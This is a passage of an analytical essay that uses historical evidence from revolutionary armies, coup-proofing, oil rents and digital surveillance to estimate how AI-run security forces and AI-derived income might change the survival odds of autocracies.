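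A peaceful movement usually needs soldiers to do less than they are ordered to, and machines built to carry out every order would remove that possibility. Rebels could still capture or hack the machines and use them against the government, but few street movements could do this. Replacing soldiers with machines should therefore reduce the chances of nonviolent movements more than those of armed ones, which already expect the government's forces to shoot at them.

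### As a campaign goes on

Security forces seem to defect early if they defect at all. In Williamson's data, 47% of nonviolent campaigns caused defections at some point. Among the longer campaigns that caused none in their first year, only 22% caused any later. The chance of defection fell by about three percentage points with each further year.

Williamson attributes this to soldiers learning about each other. On the first day of protests, nobody knows whether the next platoon will obey. After a year in which every platoon has obeyed, a soldier considering refusal has strong evidence that he would be alone. Protesters see the same evidence, and many stop coming. The predicted chance that a nonviolent campaign succeeds in a given year falls from about 25% in the first year to about 10% in the tenth.

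But the same pattern would appear even if soldiers learned nothing. Some armies are more loyal than others from the start, and disloyal ones defect quickly, so the campaigns still running after a year are mostly those facing loyal armies. The effect of time also loses statistical significance when Williamson leaves out the years after a campaign's first defection (p = 0.12), and in a separate model that controls for both the campaign's goals and the country's characteristics.

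Under both explanations, if a ruler had a loyal machine force, everybody would know on the first day that it would not defect, instead of taking a year to find out. Protesters would lose the period of uncertainty in which they have had most of their successes, and some people might decide not to start protesting.

### Armies that came out of a revolution

Some regimes have had armies that hardly ever refused orders. Jean Lachapelle, Steven Levitsky, Lucan Way and Adam Casey argue in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (2020) that autocracies founded in violent social revolution last unusually long. Revolutionaries who seize land and overturn the social order soon face civil war or foreign attack. Those who survive emerge with a united party and an army they built themselves, commanded by their own veterans. They have also usually destroyed the old army, the landowners and any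 other group that could organise against them.

By a rough count, the revolutionary regimes of Mexico, the Soviet Union, Albania, Yugoslavia, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Iran had ruled for a combined total of about 470 years by 2015, and four of them had broken down. That is a breakdown rate of 0.9% a year, about a fifth of the 4.6% average for autocracies since 1946.

The list is biased toward long-lived regimes, though, because they are better known. Adding the Hungarian Soviet Republic of 1919, the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, the first Taliban government in Afghanistan and the Sandinistas in Nicaragua adds only 20 years of rule but doubles the number of breakdowns. This raises the breakdown rate to 1.6% a year and the multiplier to just under 0.4, and a fuller list could change both figures again.

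No coup ended any of these twelve regimes, although a failed one hastened the end of the Soviet Union. Foreign armies destroyed three, and the ruling parties of Mexico and Nicaragua handed over power after losing elections. Including regimes that came out of wars of independence weakens this pattern. In Algeria, Colonel Houari Boumédiène overthrew the country's first president in 1965, three years after independence.

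A security force can stay loyal even when some of its members refuse orders. In May 1989 the Chinese leadership ordered troops to clear protesters from Beijing. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the most important armies near the capital, refused to lead his men in. His superiors replaced him, and his army and other units carried out the order in June. His refusal changed very little because he could not expect others to follow him.

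Loyal soldiers account for only part of the multiplier of 0.2 to 0.4, because these regimes also had strong parties and no organised rivals. Both would have helped them survive even with an ordinary army.

### Dividing the army to prevent coups

Most rulers have not fought a revolution, so they look for other ways to keep soldiers loyal. Political scientists call these methods coup-proofing. A common one is counterbalancing, in which the ruler creates a presidential guard or a militia outside the army's chain of command. Plotters in the army then have to win over that force or defeat it.

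Erica De Bruin finds that counterbalancing the military with rival forces makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, but that creating a new rival force raises the risk of an attempt in the following year. The coup that Nkrumah's guard regiment helped provoke in Ghana fits this pattern.

Counterbalancing can also make the army less reliable against a crowd. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, cites earlier studies that found it increases defection during uprisings, because soldiers resent their treatment and commanders find it harder to monitor them. One of these studies, by Philipp Lutscher, found a U-shaped pattern, with the fewest defections at medium levels of counterbalancing. A ruler who divides his army may therefore make a coup less likely but a successful uprising more likely.

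Dworschak's own result seems to contradict this. As a country's security forces become more divided, the chance of defection in a year of conflict falls from 76% to 14%. But these figures are for countries with very little risk of a coup, where governments divide their forces so that each can specialise, not to prevent coups. India, for example, keeps a large conventional army for a possible war with Pakistan and separate units to fight insurgents. Dworschak argues that specialised forces are better at handling unrest, so their members stay loyal because they expect the government to win.

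Peace Science Digest repeats the fall from 76% to 14% as the result for "an average country". The country is average in income, military spending and other respects, but its coup risk is close to the lowest in the data. Dworschak measures that risk with an index by Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer, which combines the strength of civil society, the regime's legitimacy and recent coups. His published coefficients allow the same calculation at other levels of risk. In the table, "moderately divided" means about five separate forces, one of which has roughly 70% of the personnel.

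| Coup risk | Chance of defection, single force | Chance of defection, moderately divided | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the lowest in the data | 76% | 14% | 0.2 |
| Median | 42% | 16% | 0.4 |
| Near the highest in the data | 3% | 21% | 6 |

At median coup risk, the effect is about half as strong as the published figures suggest. At high coup risk it reverses, which agrees with the earlier studies, though Dworschak gives only an 83% probability that the effect there is positive and declines to treat its size as a measure of counterbalancing. The estimates in the first column have undivided forces defecting in 76% of conflict years where coups are least likely and in only 3% where they are most likely. Defections occurred in only 22% of the campaign-years Dworschak studied, so these estimates are hard to believe. They probably come from applying the model to combinations that are rare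 in the data.

Tunisia's army stayed loyal under one president, but units defected under the next. Habib Bourguiba funded the army well, let its brigades train together and kept a large separate force for ordinary unrest. The army resented having to help suppress the uprisings of 1978 and 1984, but it obeyed. His successor, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept the army small and short of equipment. When mass protests began in the winter of 2010–11, the units he sent in lacked the training and equipment to deal with them, and were the first to defect.

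### What coup-proofing costs

A ruler who fears his officers often makes the army worse at fighting. He may promote relatives instead of good commanders and move officers before they can build a following. He may also forbid joint exercises, because learning to coordinate would help units stage a coup. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt studied interstate wars between 1967 and 1999 and found that the side that had done more coup-proofing than its opponent tended to fight less effectively.

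Saddam Hussein's tight control over his officers weakened Iraq's army in its war with Iran. He kept that control for the first years of the war, and in February 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula. He then gave commanders more freedom, promoted more of them for competence and allowed large, realistic exercises. His forces retook the peninsula in April 1988 in less than two days. Iraq also had more weapons by then and Iran was exhausted, so the reforms don't explain the whole change.

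Machines could free a ruler from much of this choice. If he trusted a robot force, he could let its units train together and put the best systems in command without fearing a coup. He would lose part of this advantage if he did not trust the engineers who controlled the force. Splitting control of the units among several suppliers would protect him against any one of them, but the units might then coordinate as badly as rival human armies do.

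### Which force is most like one that cannot refuse

Divided armies are the weakest match for AI forces because their soldiers can still refuse orders. Counterbalancing mainly makes it harder for soldiers to act together, and the evidence suggests it can make them more willing to abandon the ruler when crowds protest.

The closest human equivalent to a force of machines is probably one whose members are tied to the ruler personally. In Bahrain in 2011, about 70% of the population was Shia, while the royal family and the troops it relied on were Sunni. Saudi Arabia sent 1,000 soldiers and the United Arab Emirates 500 police to support the monarchy. The military stayed loyal and the uprising failed. Syria's Alawite rulers relied on officers from their own minority, but many ordinary soldiers belonged to the Sunni majority, and the army split. A ruler who replaced those soldiers with machines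 would not have to worry about the sympathies of the lower ranks.

*Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* argues that when a dictator has security forces of this personal kind, people are less likely to begin a major nonviolent uprising, and the forces are more likely to repress one that does begin. Studies of defection cannot detect the first effect because they include only campaigns that took place. With machines, the first effect may be the larger one, because people who know that nobody will refuse to shoot have less reason to risk an uprising. But the finding does not provide a multiplier that a forecaster could use for AI.

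Among the comparisons with numbers, revolutionary regimes are the nearest match for the breakdown of an autocracy. Their armies stayed loyal through famines, lost wars and succession struggles, and everyone knew in advance that they probably would. The multiplier of 0.2 to 0.4 is best treated as the most protection a loyal machine force could plausibly provide, because so much of these regimes' protection comes from the party. It also applies to the regime, not its leader. The Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 without soldiers firing a shot, and the regime lasted another 27 years. A ruler whose machines obeyed him alone would be safer from his colleagues than Khrushchev was, but he might leave no party capable of ruling after his death.

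For an uprising that has already begun, the campaigns without defections are a better guide. If every nonviolent campaign that succeeded with a defection would have failed without one, the success rate would have been about 25% instead of 53%, a multiplier of roughly 0.5. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the rulers would have fallen anyway. *Updating Nonviolent Campaigns*, which introduces a newer version of the same data, reports that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has declined since 2001, so 53% is too high a starting point for a forecast today.

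Some rulers lost power even though their security forces stayed loyal. South Africa's police and soldiers did not defect during the nonviolent campaign against apartheid that began in 1952, which failed, or during the campaign of 1984 to 1994, which succeeded. By then foreign governments had imposed sanctions, the movement was much larger, and the economy depended on black workers who could strike, a dependence that robot police would not have changed.

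## Oil rents and rulers who need fewer taxpayers

A ruler with a large oil field depends much less on workers than South Africa's government did. A small workforce can produce most of the state's income, and foreigners buy the oil. Oil states are therefore the main historical comparison for an economy that no longer needs most people's labour.

### How oil money could protect a ruler

In economics, "rent" is income from owning something scarce, beyond what it costs to produce. A rentier state funds itself largely with such income instead of taxing what its people earn. The economist Hossein Mahdavy developed the idea in a 1970 study of Iran.

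*Oil and political survival* (Andersen and Aslaksen, 2013) reviews this literature and describes three ways oil rent could keep a ruler in power. He can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how he spends the money. He can buy support with jobs, subsidies and contracts. He can also use his wealth to stop people from forming unions, business associations and other groups that do not depend on the state. If all this fails, he can use oil money to pay for soldiers and police.

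In Ecuador in 1989, 14.5% of oil revenue went directly to the military, and another 67.6% paid for public wages and programmes such as rural roads. In Trinidad and Tobago, the government's share of formal employment reached 50% during the oil boom. Both countries were democracies at the time, so elected governments also spend oil money this way.

### Why oil could also invite a coup

Oil makes power more valuable to whoever holds it, which gives rivals a reason to seize it. Crespo Cuaresma, Oberhofer and Raschky (2008), in *Oil and the duration of dictatorships*, model the choice facing a dictator's "kingmakers", the people whose support he needs. The dictator shares the oil revenue equally with k kingmakers. If they stage a coup, it succeeds with probability π, and one of them, chosen at random, becomes dictator. If it fails, they lose everything. Their equations can be rearranged to show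 that a kingmaker prefers a coup when

π · G / k > (1 − π) · V

Here V is the value of his present position, including his share of the oil, and G is how much more the dictator's position is worth. With nine kingmakers, G has to be more than nine times V if the chance of success is 50%, and more than 36 times V if it is 20%.

More oil raises V, so the model predicts fewer coups, but this prediction assumes an equal split. If the dictator keeps most of the oil for himself, more oil raises G faster than V and makes a coup more attractive. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues cite Nigeria, a major oil producer, where another economist counted eight successful coups between 1960 and 1993.

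In the formula, machines would differ from oil because a loyal robot guard would reduce π, the chance that a coup succeeds. Cutting π from 50% to 20% deters a kingmaker as much as making his present position four times as valuable.

### How long leaders last

Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues tested their model on 106 dictators in power between 1980 and 2004. After five years, 71% of the dictators in oil-producing countries were still in office, compared with 60% of the others. After 20 years, the figures were 29% and 12%. These differences imply a multiplier of 0.6 to 0.7 on the hazard of losing office for any reason, including natural death. They are not adjusted for other differences between oil producers and other countries.

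The adjusted results are harder to interpret because the effect of oil production depends on the world oil price. The printed formula uses the logarithm of the product of production and price, whose effect the model could not separate from the effects of production and price alone. If the researchers instead multiplied the two logarithms, as is usual, a tenfold increase in production multiplies the hazard by 0.75 at a price of $11 a barrel, 0.93 at the average price of $22 and 1.05 at $35. On this reading, oil production protects a dictator mainly when oil is cheap. The rentier argument does not predict this pattern, although the pattern fits the idea that expensive oil tempts rivals.

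Andersen and Aslaksen instead measure how long the leader's party stays in power, or the leader himself if he has no party, so a handover between party colleagues does not count as a loss. Across 500 such periods between 1975 and 2006, each additional percentage point of GDP from oil production lengthened the expected time in power by 1.1%. An increase of one standard deviation, about 14 percentage points, lengthened it by about ten months, from 4.95 to 5.77 years.

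This average covers both democracies, where oil had no reliable effect, and autocracies, where each percentage point of GDP from oil production added 2.9% to the time in power. If oil production rose from nothing to 40% of GDP, a plausible level for a Gulf state, an autocrat's party would stay in power about 3.1 times as long (1.029⁴⁰). If the hazard of losing power were constant, this would multiply it by about 0.32. The model's hazard rises and then falls, so this conversion is rough.

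The estimate for autocracies comes from only 77 periods in power, and it weakens when Andersen and Aslaksen control for the type of autocracy. Many of the richest oil states are monarchies, and it is unclear from the data how much of their stability comes from oil rather than the royal family. Minerals such as copper and gold tended instead to shorten undemocratic governments' time in power. Andersen and Aslaksen suggest that the opposition can often exploit minerals itself, whereas most oil requires expensive equipment and is easier for a government to control.

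### Whether regimes last

These estimates cover leaders and their parties, whereas Smith (2004), in *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World, 1960–1999*, studied regime failure in 107 developing countries. Oil wealth was associated with more durable regimes, fewer civil wars and fewer protests against the state. Differences in repression did not explain the greater durability. Smith also found that oil price booms and busts had no significant effect on durability, which is surprising if regimes survive by continually buying support.

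Oil may protect rulers less well against armed rebels. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) describes a growing consensus that oil-rich autocrats often face violent challenges but seem to suppress other kinds of pressure easily. Smith's result on civil war suggests the opposite. The oil's location may partly explain the disagreement, since Andersen and Aslaksen cite research in which onshore oil raises the risk of conflict but offshore oil does not.

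The most useful estimates for a forecaster come from *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2013), which covers autocracies in 114 countries from 1947 to 2007. It distinguishes breakdowns that led to democracy (2.2% a year) from those that led to a new autocracy (2.4% a year). It also separates two comparisons that other researchers often combine, one between countries with different average oil incomes and one between years when a single country's oil income is above or below its own average.

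The table converts their coefficients into multipliers, with approximate 95% intervals in brackets. A tenfold rise is, for example, an increase from $100 to $1,000 of oil income per person, and the Gulf-state level is about $8,000.

| How the autocracy ends | Comparison | Tenfold rise in oil income | From none to a Gulf-state level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breakdown | Between countries | 0.85 (0.74 to 0.97) | 0.53 (0.31 to 0.90) |
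| Any breakdown | Within a country | 0.51 (0.29 to 0.92) | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.73) |
| Replaced by a democracy | Between countries | 0.68 (0.52 to 0.89) | 0.22 (0.08 to 0.63) |
| Replaced by a democracy | Within a country | 0.92 (0.39 to 2.2) | 0.71 (0.02 to 20) |
| Replaced by another autocracy | Between countries | 0.95 (0.76 to 1.2) | 0.81 (0.34 to 2.0) |
| Replaced by another autocracy | Within a country | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.85) | 0.04 (0.004 to 0.52) |

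Countries with more oil are less likely to become democracies, but the data show no clear effect on democratization when a country's own oil income rises. A rise in oil income does make a rival group less likely to take over and set up a new autocracy. Wright and colleagues also found that dictatorships with more oil income spend more on their militaries. They suggest that this deters coups, but they did not directly estimate the effect of oil on coups.

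AI would bring change within each country, so the within-country estimates seem more relevant. But they are also the estimates that the last column extrapolates furthest. Wright and colleagues used the logarithm of oil income, and the average in their data corresponds to only about $6 per person. A Gulf-state level is 2.8 standard deviations above that average. Going from no oil income to that level is a change eight times the standard deviation of movements within countries, so the multipliers of 0.07 and 0.04 describe a change that hardly any autocracy in the data experienced.

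The within-country result for all breakdowns is also sensitive to whether the model controls for how often each country's regimes broke down over the whole period, as Wright and colleagues do. Without this control, the multiplier for a tenfold rise moves from 0.51 to 0.68, closer to 1 (no effect), and its interval of 0.38 to 1.2 includes 1. The estimate for replacement by another autocracy changes less, from 0.45 to 0.52.

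### Comparing countries with their own past

As with income, differences between countries that come from history or religion can look like effects of oil. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past. They found no evidence that dependence on oil and minerals undermined democracy. The version they published in 2011 used data going back to 1800. They examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that at most eight might have suffered politically from them.

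Andersen and Ross (2014) reply in *The Big Oil Change* that the 53 countries should be compared with a control group. Many of the 53 became more democratic, but countries without oil democratized further and faster.

Their other objection is that most of the years since 1800 cannot be used to test the rentier argument. No country produced $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Nationalizations and new contracts then gave the money to governments. If the rentier argument is right, oil should have had little effect before this change.

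The rates of democratization support this account. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with at least $100 of oil income per person democratized at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries below that threshold democratized at more than twice the rate of those above it, and with a threshold of $500 the ratio was five to one. These ratios correspond to democratization multipliers of just under 0.5 and about 0.2 for countries above the thresholds. Andersen and Ross also find a strong effect after about 1980 when they compare each country with its own past, using Haber and Menaldo's data and a similar model.

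Wright and colleagues also identify a problem with one common method, which excludes countries that never change between autocracy and democracy because they offer no before and after to compare. When they applied it to Haber and Menaldo's data, the number of countries fell from 165 to 80, and the excluded countries included many rich oil states that had stayed autocratic. With all 165 countries, an extra $1,000 of oil income per person multiplied the odds of democratization by 0.36. With only the 80, the same model gave 1.3. Comparing each of the 80 with its own past raised the figure to 3.8, which would mean that oil strongly promotes democracy.

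These replies weaken Haber and Menaldo's case, but they don't establish that an increase in oil income prevents democratization. Wright and colleagues' within-country estimate for the years after 1979 is a multiplier of 1.5 for a tenfold rise in oil income, with an interval from about 0.5 to 4. This estimate doesn't confirm Andersen and Ross's result, but it is too imprecise to refute it.

### How far AI income would resemble oil income

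Several writers have compared AI to oil. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, just as rentier states neglect citizens whose work they do not need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation, and that this dependence could fade as AI replaces them, even if nobody stages a coup. Neither work estimates by what factor AI would change the risk of coups or regime breakdown.

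The comparison between AI and oil is strongest for taxes. A government that could collect most of its revenue from a few data centres would resemble one that collects it from a few oil fields. But AI might destroy other jobs as it generates income, which oil usually doesn't, and rulers have often used oil income to create government jobs.

Oil states still need people. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and nearly halted exports, which helped bring down the shah. They were a small part of the workforce, but the state could not do without them. Engineers at data centres and power stations could have similar power. Oil did not remove the need for loyal soldiers either. King Idris of Libya had large oil revenues when army officers overthrew him in 1969.

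If oil protects autocrats partly by paying for a larger or more loyal army, some of its effect overlaps with that of an army of machines. A forecaster who multiplies one factor for AI income by another for loyal machines would then count some of that protection twice.

Ownership may matter as much as the amount of money. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little to prevent democratization when foreign companies kept the profits. Most countries have no leading AI company, so their governments could be in the same position as oil producers before the 1970s, with the profits going abroad. Even a government that captures the income could lose it if competition drives down the price of AI services. Algeria's oil revenue collapsed when prices fell in 1986. Riots followed in 1988, and the government legalized opposition parties the next year.

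If an autocracy did capture a Gulf-sized income from AI, it would be reasonable to start by multiplying its hazard of regime breakdown by about 0.5. That matches the between-country estimate for a Gulf-state level of oil and the within-country estimate for the smaller, tenfold rise. The much lower figures in the table depend on changes that most autocracies have not experienced.

Evidence from oil gives little reason to raise estimates of the risk of democratic breakdown. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) finds that natural resource windfalls have no effect on the political system in democracies but significant effects in autocracies. This is weak evidence about AI, because few democracies have ever depended mainly on resource rents. Norway, for example, was a long-established democracy before it found oil, and its citizens still work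 and pay high taxes.

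## Digital surveillance in place of police and informers

Digital surveillance may let a government manage with fewer police, whereas oil money can pay for more. Of the six comparisons, this is the only one in which rulers have used AI itself. Researchers have measured the effect of digital surveillance on protest in some detail but know much less about whether it keeps rulers in power.

### Facial recognition in Chinese cities

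In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied how Chinese local governments bought and used facial recognition. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. To measure unrest, they used GDELT, a database of events extracted automatically from news reports, and found 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott something.

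They first tested whether unrest led to purchases, using quarterly data for each prefecture, an administrative area that usually contains a city and its surroundings. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, security agencies signed 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition contracts the next quarter. Based on the paper's averages, about 18 more events led to 0.7 more contracts than the usual 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that agencies were reacting to it.

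An economic boom could still have raised both unrest and police budgets, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather as an instrument for local unrest. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, people in a city may be ready to protest too, but a thunderstorm can keep them at home. An algorithm chose the combinations of local weather and unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest.

Purchases also followed the unrest that these combinations predicted, with a larger estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But this method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24. The true effect is therefore probably closer to the simple estimate of 0.20 than to the published figures.

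Security agencies also bought more cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired significantly fewer people, and a larger share of their recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is direct evidence that AI replaced some police work, although the departments still needed people to analyse what the software found.

### What the software did to unrest

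Agencies buy more surveillance where they expect unrest, so comparing unrest between places with more and less surveillance would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually increases unrest had less effect in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition. A one-standard-deviation increase in facial recognition contracts reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, with a 95% interval from almost nothing to about half. Where agencies had also bought many cameras, the paper describes the reduction as half, though its coefficients imply 60% to 70%. Cameras without the software had no clear effect.

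AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not significantly reduce the effect of the weather. This supports the view that surveillance made the difference, rather than some general quality of well-run cities. But the confidence intervals for the two kinds of AI overlap, so the contrast is weaker than it first appears.

The one-quarter reduction in the effect of weather is good evidence that surveillance dampens flare-ups, but the study gives no reliable estimate of the fall in total unrest. In average weather, prefectures with one standard deviation more facial recognition had only about 0.15 fewer events every three months, out of an average of 2.4. With the full set of controls, even this difference is indistinguishable from zero. The estimated difference may understate the benefit to the government, because the software went to places prone to unrest.

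This evidence also provides no multiplier for regime breakdown, because China's regime survived throughout. Beraja and colleagues say they do not consider AI the main source of China's political stability. They also find that the technology spreads. Companies that won security contracts after unrest released about 49% more software within two years, and their chance of starting to export tripled.

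### Protest and survival across autocracies

Evidence on survival requires data from many countries. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) scored autocracies between 2000 and 2017 on an index of six practices: censoring social media, monitoring it, shutting it down, shutting down the internet, filtering the internet and promoting state-controlled alternatives. *The Digital Dictators*, a *Foreign Affairs* article by the same researchers, states that autocracies using digital repression face a lower risk of protest, according to a passage quoted in Democracy Digest. The 2020 working paper gives the size of the effect.

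The table shows what happens when the index rises by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation. Without the rise, an autocracy has a 58% chance of at least one protest of 50 or more people in a year, and about a 3.8% chance of collapse.

| Event | Comparison | Change in annual chance (percentage points) | Approximate hazard multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one protest | Within a regime over time | −4.8 | 0.87 | 0.80 to 0.96 |
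| Regime collapse | Across regimes | −1.2 | 0.67 | 0.36 to 0.98 |
| Regime collapse | Within a regime over time | −0.4 | 0.90 | 0.69 to 1.1 |

More repressive regimes collapse less often, but it isn't clear that a regime becomes less likely to collapse when it increases its digital repression. The difference between regimes is not statistically significant under more standard methods. The data include only 35 collapses, and one alternative model finds an effect in the opposite direction, though that estimate is very imprecise.

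Estimates of the effect on protest agree more on its direction than on its size. A standard regression that compares each regime with its own past gives a reduction of 35 percentage points instead of 5, with an interval from 1 to 68. Such estimates may be too high. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Mehdi Shadmehr argue that repression works better against people who rebel for psychological rewards than against those who rebel for material ones, and that governments use it more against the first group. If so, the measured effect comes disproportionately from the cases where repression works best.

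Cambodia shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of digital repression. Mass protests followed a fraudulent election in July 2013. The government used force, temporarily blocked Facebook and closed internet cafes in one province. It set up a "Cyber War Team" in late 2014 and took wide powers over telecommunications companies in 2015. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. Frantz and colleagues credit the digital measures for this decline, but they also write that the movement was already fading in July 2014, before the most ambitious of those measures.

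The index is also a loose proxy for AI. Only one of its six items measures surveillance, and a government can score highly by switching off the internet, which requires no AI.

### Why fewer protests may not make a ruler safer

Protest is only one of several competing risks to a regime. Frantz and colleagues report that coups ended about a third of the autocracies that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16%. Of those that fell from 2001 to 2017, coups ended 9% and protests 23%. If surveillance reduces the hazard of protest-driven breakdown by 13%, in line with the first row of the table, and affects nothing else, the total hazard of breakdown falls by only 3%, a multiplier of 0.97. Preventing every breakdown caused by protest would give a multiplier of 0.77.

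Elections ended about as many regimes as protests in the later period, and some of those elections took place amid mass protests. Counting all of them as protest-driven would lower the two multipliers to 0.94 and 0.54. But applying the 13% to any breakdowns is questionable, because a tool that discourages a march of 50 people may do little against a crowd of half a million.

A lack of protest can also hide discontent. Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one spy for every 66 citizens. The country had little mass protest for 36 years after the 1953 uprising, and then its government collapsed within weeks. The loss of Soviet protection explains much of the timing. But people who expect informers everywhere hide their opinions from their neighbours as well as the police, so nobody knows how many others would join a protest until a large one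 takes place.

Facial recognition has not ended this kind of surprise. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in the city of Ürümqi, people in Shanghai, Beijing and other heavily monitored Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions. Police traced some of the protesters afterwards, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

The number of protests is also a poor measure of how hard a government works to suppress dissent. *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016) uses rainfall to isolate changes in dissent in African provinces and American states, and finds that where governments repress people in advance, dissent has no significant effect on how much they repress afterwards. If a country has few protests and few crackdowns, its people may therefore be content, or its police may be arresting organisers early.

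*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) gives a reason to expect more of these early arrests. In its game-theoretic model, technology can help both sides, since phones and social media let opponents organise and also let governments watch them. In their summary for Political Violence at a Glance, *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022), Dragu and Lupu predict that governments will use the technology to stop movements from forming, and they expect governments to get better at this. But if part of the new surveillance only offsets new ways of organising, a regime could watch its citizens far more closely than before and be only slightly safer.

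However, fewer protests could protect a ruler from his own army. Milan Svolik argues in *Contracting on Violence* that when a dictator faces mass, organised opposition, only the military can defeat it, which gives officers leverage over him. If surveillance stops such opposition from forming, he needs the army less and can concede less to it. The coup hazard might then fall as well, and the calculation above would overstate the risk to the ruler. Neither the Chinese study nor the cross-country one tests this.

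### The people behind the cameras

Surveillance has so far helped the people who carry out violence choose their targets, but it has not replaced them, because police still have to act on what it finds. In Egypt, the government began installing spyware on dissidents' phones in 2016, and by 2019 police had arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result, according to reports that Frantz and colleagues cite. Their own data show that when autocracies increase digital repression, they also increase torture and political killings.

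Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, model a ruler who depends on a security agency with its own interests. The agency can use its political influence to take some of the benefits of power from him, or it can enrich itself through corruption, which takes nothing from him directly. Yet in the model he is more likely to survive when corruption is impossible and politics is the agency's only option, because opportunities for corruption distort the agency's incentives to prevent threats to his rule.

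With facial recognition, fewer patrol officers can take a bribe to look away, but an analyst at a desk can delete a record or sell access to it. The software may also weaken local officials. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) describes agents who know better than their superiors which protests they can control. That knowledge makes them more effective but also lets them defy orders. If officials in the capital can see the same video as the local police chief, he will find it harder to claim that a crowd was too large to disperse.

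But the head of the agency that runs the surveillance system becomes more powerful. South Korea's President Park Chung-hee relied on his intelligence service to control his opponents, and in October 1979 its head, Kim Jae-gyu, shot him dead at a private dinner.

### From surveillance to full replacement

*Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (Svolik 2012) quotes David Hume's remark that a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Every government in these studies still depended on the willingness of its police and soldiers to obey. Surveillance helped these governments find opponents, but people refuse orders at a later stage, when they have to make an arrest or fire on a crowd. The measured effects therefore leave out the main change that a machine police force would bring,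 which is to remove the people who can refuse.

That change may differ in kind from the one already measured. In the model in *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019), rulers who can fully repress political action create despotic regimes. Rulers with moderate capacity may choose to allow open opposition, because the threat gives their own supporters a reason to defend them. Slantchev and Matush add that even a moderate change in capacity might drastically change a ruler's policy. If so, a government could tolerate some opposition for years while it added cameras, then ban it once machines could enforce the ban.

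AI has also improved since the Chinese contract data ended in 2019. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that state surveillance already involves classifying text, mapping social networks and writing code, and that widely available language models can do all three. It describes banned accounts whose users had ChatGPT debug a tool for monitoring social media and analyse screenshots announcing Uyghur rights protests. Such systems can do some of the desk work that Chinese police departments were still recruiting people to do.

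If digital surveillance leaves arrests to human police, a reasonable starting point is to multiply the risk of an autocracy's breakdown by about 0.9, though 0.7 is possible. Fully replacing the police could lower the risk further, and the revolutionary regimes' multipliers of 0.2 to 0.4 are a closer guide to that effect. None of these figures applies to a self-coup in a democracy, where an elected leader could buy the same software but would at first face courts, rival parties and a free press that most of these autocrats did not.

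## Does one constant multiplier describe these effects?

The comparisons so far have produced multipliers ranging from about 0.2 for revolutionary regimes to 8 for the first year after a defeat. Anyone who applies one of these multipliers to AI assumes that the effect lasts unchanged for the whole forecast and is proportionally the same in Norway as in Niger. They also assume that it grows smoothly as machines replace people, and that it still holds for rulers who depend on people far less than any ruler in the data. Some of these assumptions can change a forecast more than choosing a multiplier of 5 instead of 2.

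### Rulers who seized power

Leaders who took power irregularly, for example in a coup, show how much a multiplier can change. Debs and Goemans let the effect of irregular entry on the hazard of losing office vary with time in office, t. Their estimate is

log multiplier = 3.929 − 0.600 · ln(t)

These numbers make sense if t is in days, so the table uses days. If t were in years, a leader who had seized power would still face 51 times the normal hazard after one year and 13 times after ten, and almost none would last that long. The last column averages the multiplier over every day since the leader took office, which is the right average if the baseline hazard is constant.

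| Time in office | Multiplier at that moment | Average multiplier so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.6 | 13 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 years | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| 5 years | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 0.37 | 0.90 |

After about two years, a leader who seized power is safer from day to day than one who took office lawfully. But the early danger is so great that his overall chance of having survived stays lower for more than eight years. *Quantifying Change Over Time* (2018) warns that a coefficient changing sign does not mean the overall effect has reversed.

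The pattern is plausible. In the first weeks after a coup, other officers may attempt one of their own. A leader who gets through that period has usually purged his rivals, and he may never have to face voters. No single multiplier fits both periods, because 6.6 would be far too high for his fifth year and 1 would be too low for his first.

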